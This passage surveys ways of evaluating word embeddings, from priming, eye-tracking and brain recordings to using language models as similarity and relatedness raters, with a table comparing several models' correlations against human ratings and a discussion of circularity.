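People who rate words have time to think, and their answers may reflect personal theories about what "similar" means. Bakarov therefore separates these conscious judgments from what he calls subconscious evaluation, which uses responses that people don't deliberately control. Some researchers believe that word meaning is structured at the subconscious level, and that measuring it there would give less biased data.

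The simplest proposed replacement is priming. People recognise a word faster after a related one, and the time saved can measure how closely the two are connected. The Semantic Priming Project recorded such times for 6,337 word pairs, with 768 participants and 1,661 target words. Recognition times also depend heavily on how common a word is. In Aeschbach and colleagues' German data, recognition times correlated at 0.5 to 0.6 with how often people gave the word as an association, except among the youngest schoolchildren. Priming experiments avoid this problem by timing the same target after different words.

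A faster response in a priming experiment can't show whether two words are similar or merely related. This difficulty led Hutchison to re-examine the priming studies. When researchers collect ratings, they can at least tell people which of the two to judge.

Eye-tracking records how long readers look at each word and how often they return to it. The Provo Corpus, for instance, covers 84 people reading 55 short passages, and Bakarov describes how to turn it into a list of 1,185 words with 26 measurements each. Researchers can check whether words with similar vectors also have similar measurements. But readers may look at two words for the same amount of time because both are long or rare, not because they mean similar things.

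Brain recordings share this weakness and have several others. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow through small regions of the brain, but it records only about one image a second, and people read several words in that time. Researchers therefore have to estimate the response to each word statistically. The patterns also differ between people, and Bakarov notes that they may partly reflect a word's length or number of syllables. Electroencephalography (EEG) is faster and picks up an electrical response that is stronger when a word fits its context poorly. Researchers can compare the strength of this response with the cosine between the word's vector and the context's vector.

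Bakarov lists these methods without reporting how embeddings do on them. CogniVal, a framework published in 2019, tried them together by testing how well six kinds of embedding could predict 15 datasets of eye movements, EEG and fMRI. Its results correlated strongly between datasets and types of recording, and also with performance in applications. This is encouraging, because different kinds of recording are unlikely to share the same faults. But six embeddings are a small sample, as in the studies of applications.

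Recordings of blood flow or reading times are direct only in that nobody has to put a judgment into words. Researchers still have to assume which part of the signal reflects meaning, and that assumption is harder to check than whether a rater understood the instructions.

### Language models as raters

Human data are slow to collect. The German associations took 13 years, whereas a language model can rate tens of thousands of pairs far more quickly. Sean Trott had GPT-4 make several kinds of judgment about English words, including similarity. Trott reported in 2024 that the model's judgments correlated with human ones, in some cases as strongly as people's judgments correlate with each other, but also differed from them systematically. When Trott used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ratings in statistical analyses, the effects kept their direction, but some changed in size.

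Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, used language models to label 71,346 word pairs. By their count, all the existing human-rated lists together have only about 9,000. They needed scores for almost any pair of words because they wanted to compare topic models, which are programs that find recurring groups of words in a collection of documents.

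Each pair received one score for similarity and another for relatedness, both from 0 to 1. The instructions defined both terms, described each part of the scale and gave many examples. *Doctor–hospital*, for instance, is 0.10 for similarity and 0.95 for relatedness, and *cup–mug* is 0.90 and 0.50. *Car–automobile* is 0.98 for similarity but only 0.10 for relatedness, because relatedness here means playing different roles in the same situation, which is much narrower than having any connection.

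To check the models, Xiao and colleagues had them score 659 pairs that people had already rated for both notions. The table gives Pearson correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings.

| Rater | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.885 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Grok | 0.706 | 0.848 |
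| Average of DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen | 0.892 | 0.880 |
| The same three and Claude | 0.903 | 0.883 |

These correlations are high. For comparison, a typical rater on *SimLex-999* correlated at 0.78 with the average of the others, though the pairs and the type of correlation differ. The instructions mattered somewhat. When DeepSeek-V4 had to give its scores before its reasons, its correlations fell to 0.828 and 0.809. When it got definitions without the scale and the examples, they were 0.869 and 0.809, so it didn't depend heavily on the examples. Xiao and colleagues chose the instructions and the models using the same 659 pairs, which inflates the figures slightly.

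With separate scores for similarity and relatedness, *cup–coffee* can be low on the first and high on the second, which no rewording of a single scale would allow. The instructions also set a convention for opposites, giving *hot–cold* 0.10 for similarity. Human raters could use two scales as well, as the people who rated the 659 pairs did.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the labels so that they could score new pairs with little compute. It did much worse than the language models, with Spearman correlations of 0.667 for similarity and 0.506 for relatedness on the 659 pairs. Xiao and colleagues say that it substantially outperforms every alternative, but the gain is large only for relatedness, where the best alternative reached 0.239. For similarity, the Wu–Palmer formula, which needs no training, reached 0.620, and the network's inputs include information from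 WordNet.

The main danger of labels from language models is circularity, because these models, like embeddings, learn about words largely from text. If text misrepresents some aspect of meaning, such as the colour of bananas, both may make the same mistake, and the embedding will then score well because of it. Averaging several models removes the errors peculiar to each, but not those they share. A model's training data may also include published human ratings, in which case the model could reproduce them for well-known pairs but do worse on new ones.

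The same concern applies to associations. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) consists of responses from three language models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) ran models 126 times on each cue word and asked for five associates each time, which gave about 620 usable responses per cue. That is twice as many as De Deyne and colleagues required, but repeated runs of one model show only how much its answers vary by chance, while human norms also capture differences between people's experiences.

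Researchers now use language models to process parts of some human datasets. Aeschbach and colleagues used one to correct the spelling of the last 3% of their German responses, after it had given the right correction in 66% of test cases. They kept the original responses in the dataset so that other researchers can undo the changes.

One way to avoid this circularity is to test the labels on something other than ratings. Xiao and colleagues used their network to score the word groups produced by different topic models for similarity and relatedness, and compared these scores with how well the topic models did in applications. Topic models with higher relatedness scores were better at finding documents on the same subject, and those with higher similarity scores were worse, when the other score was held constant. The pattern was reversed for a search that should return the same documents for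 synonyms such as *increase* and *rise*. The synonym search is close to a similarity test, but finding documents on the same subject is not, and neither result depends on whether the language models' scores match human ratings.
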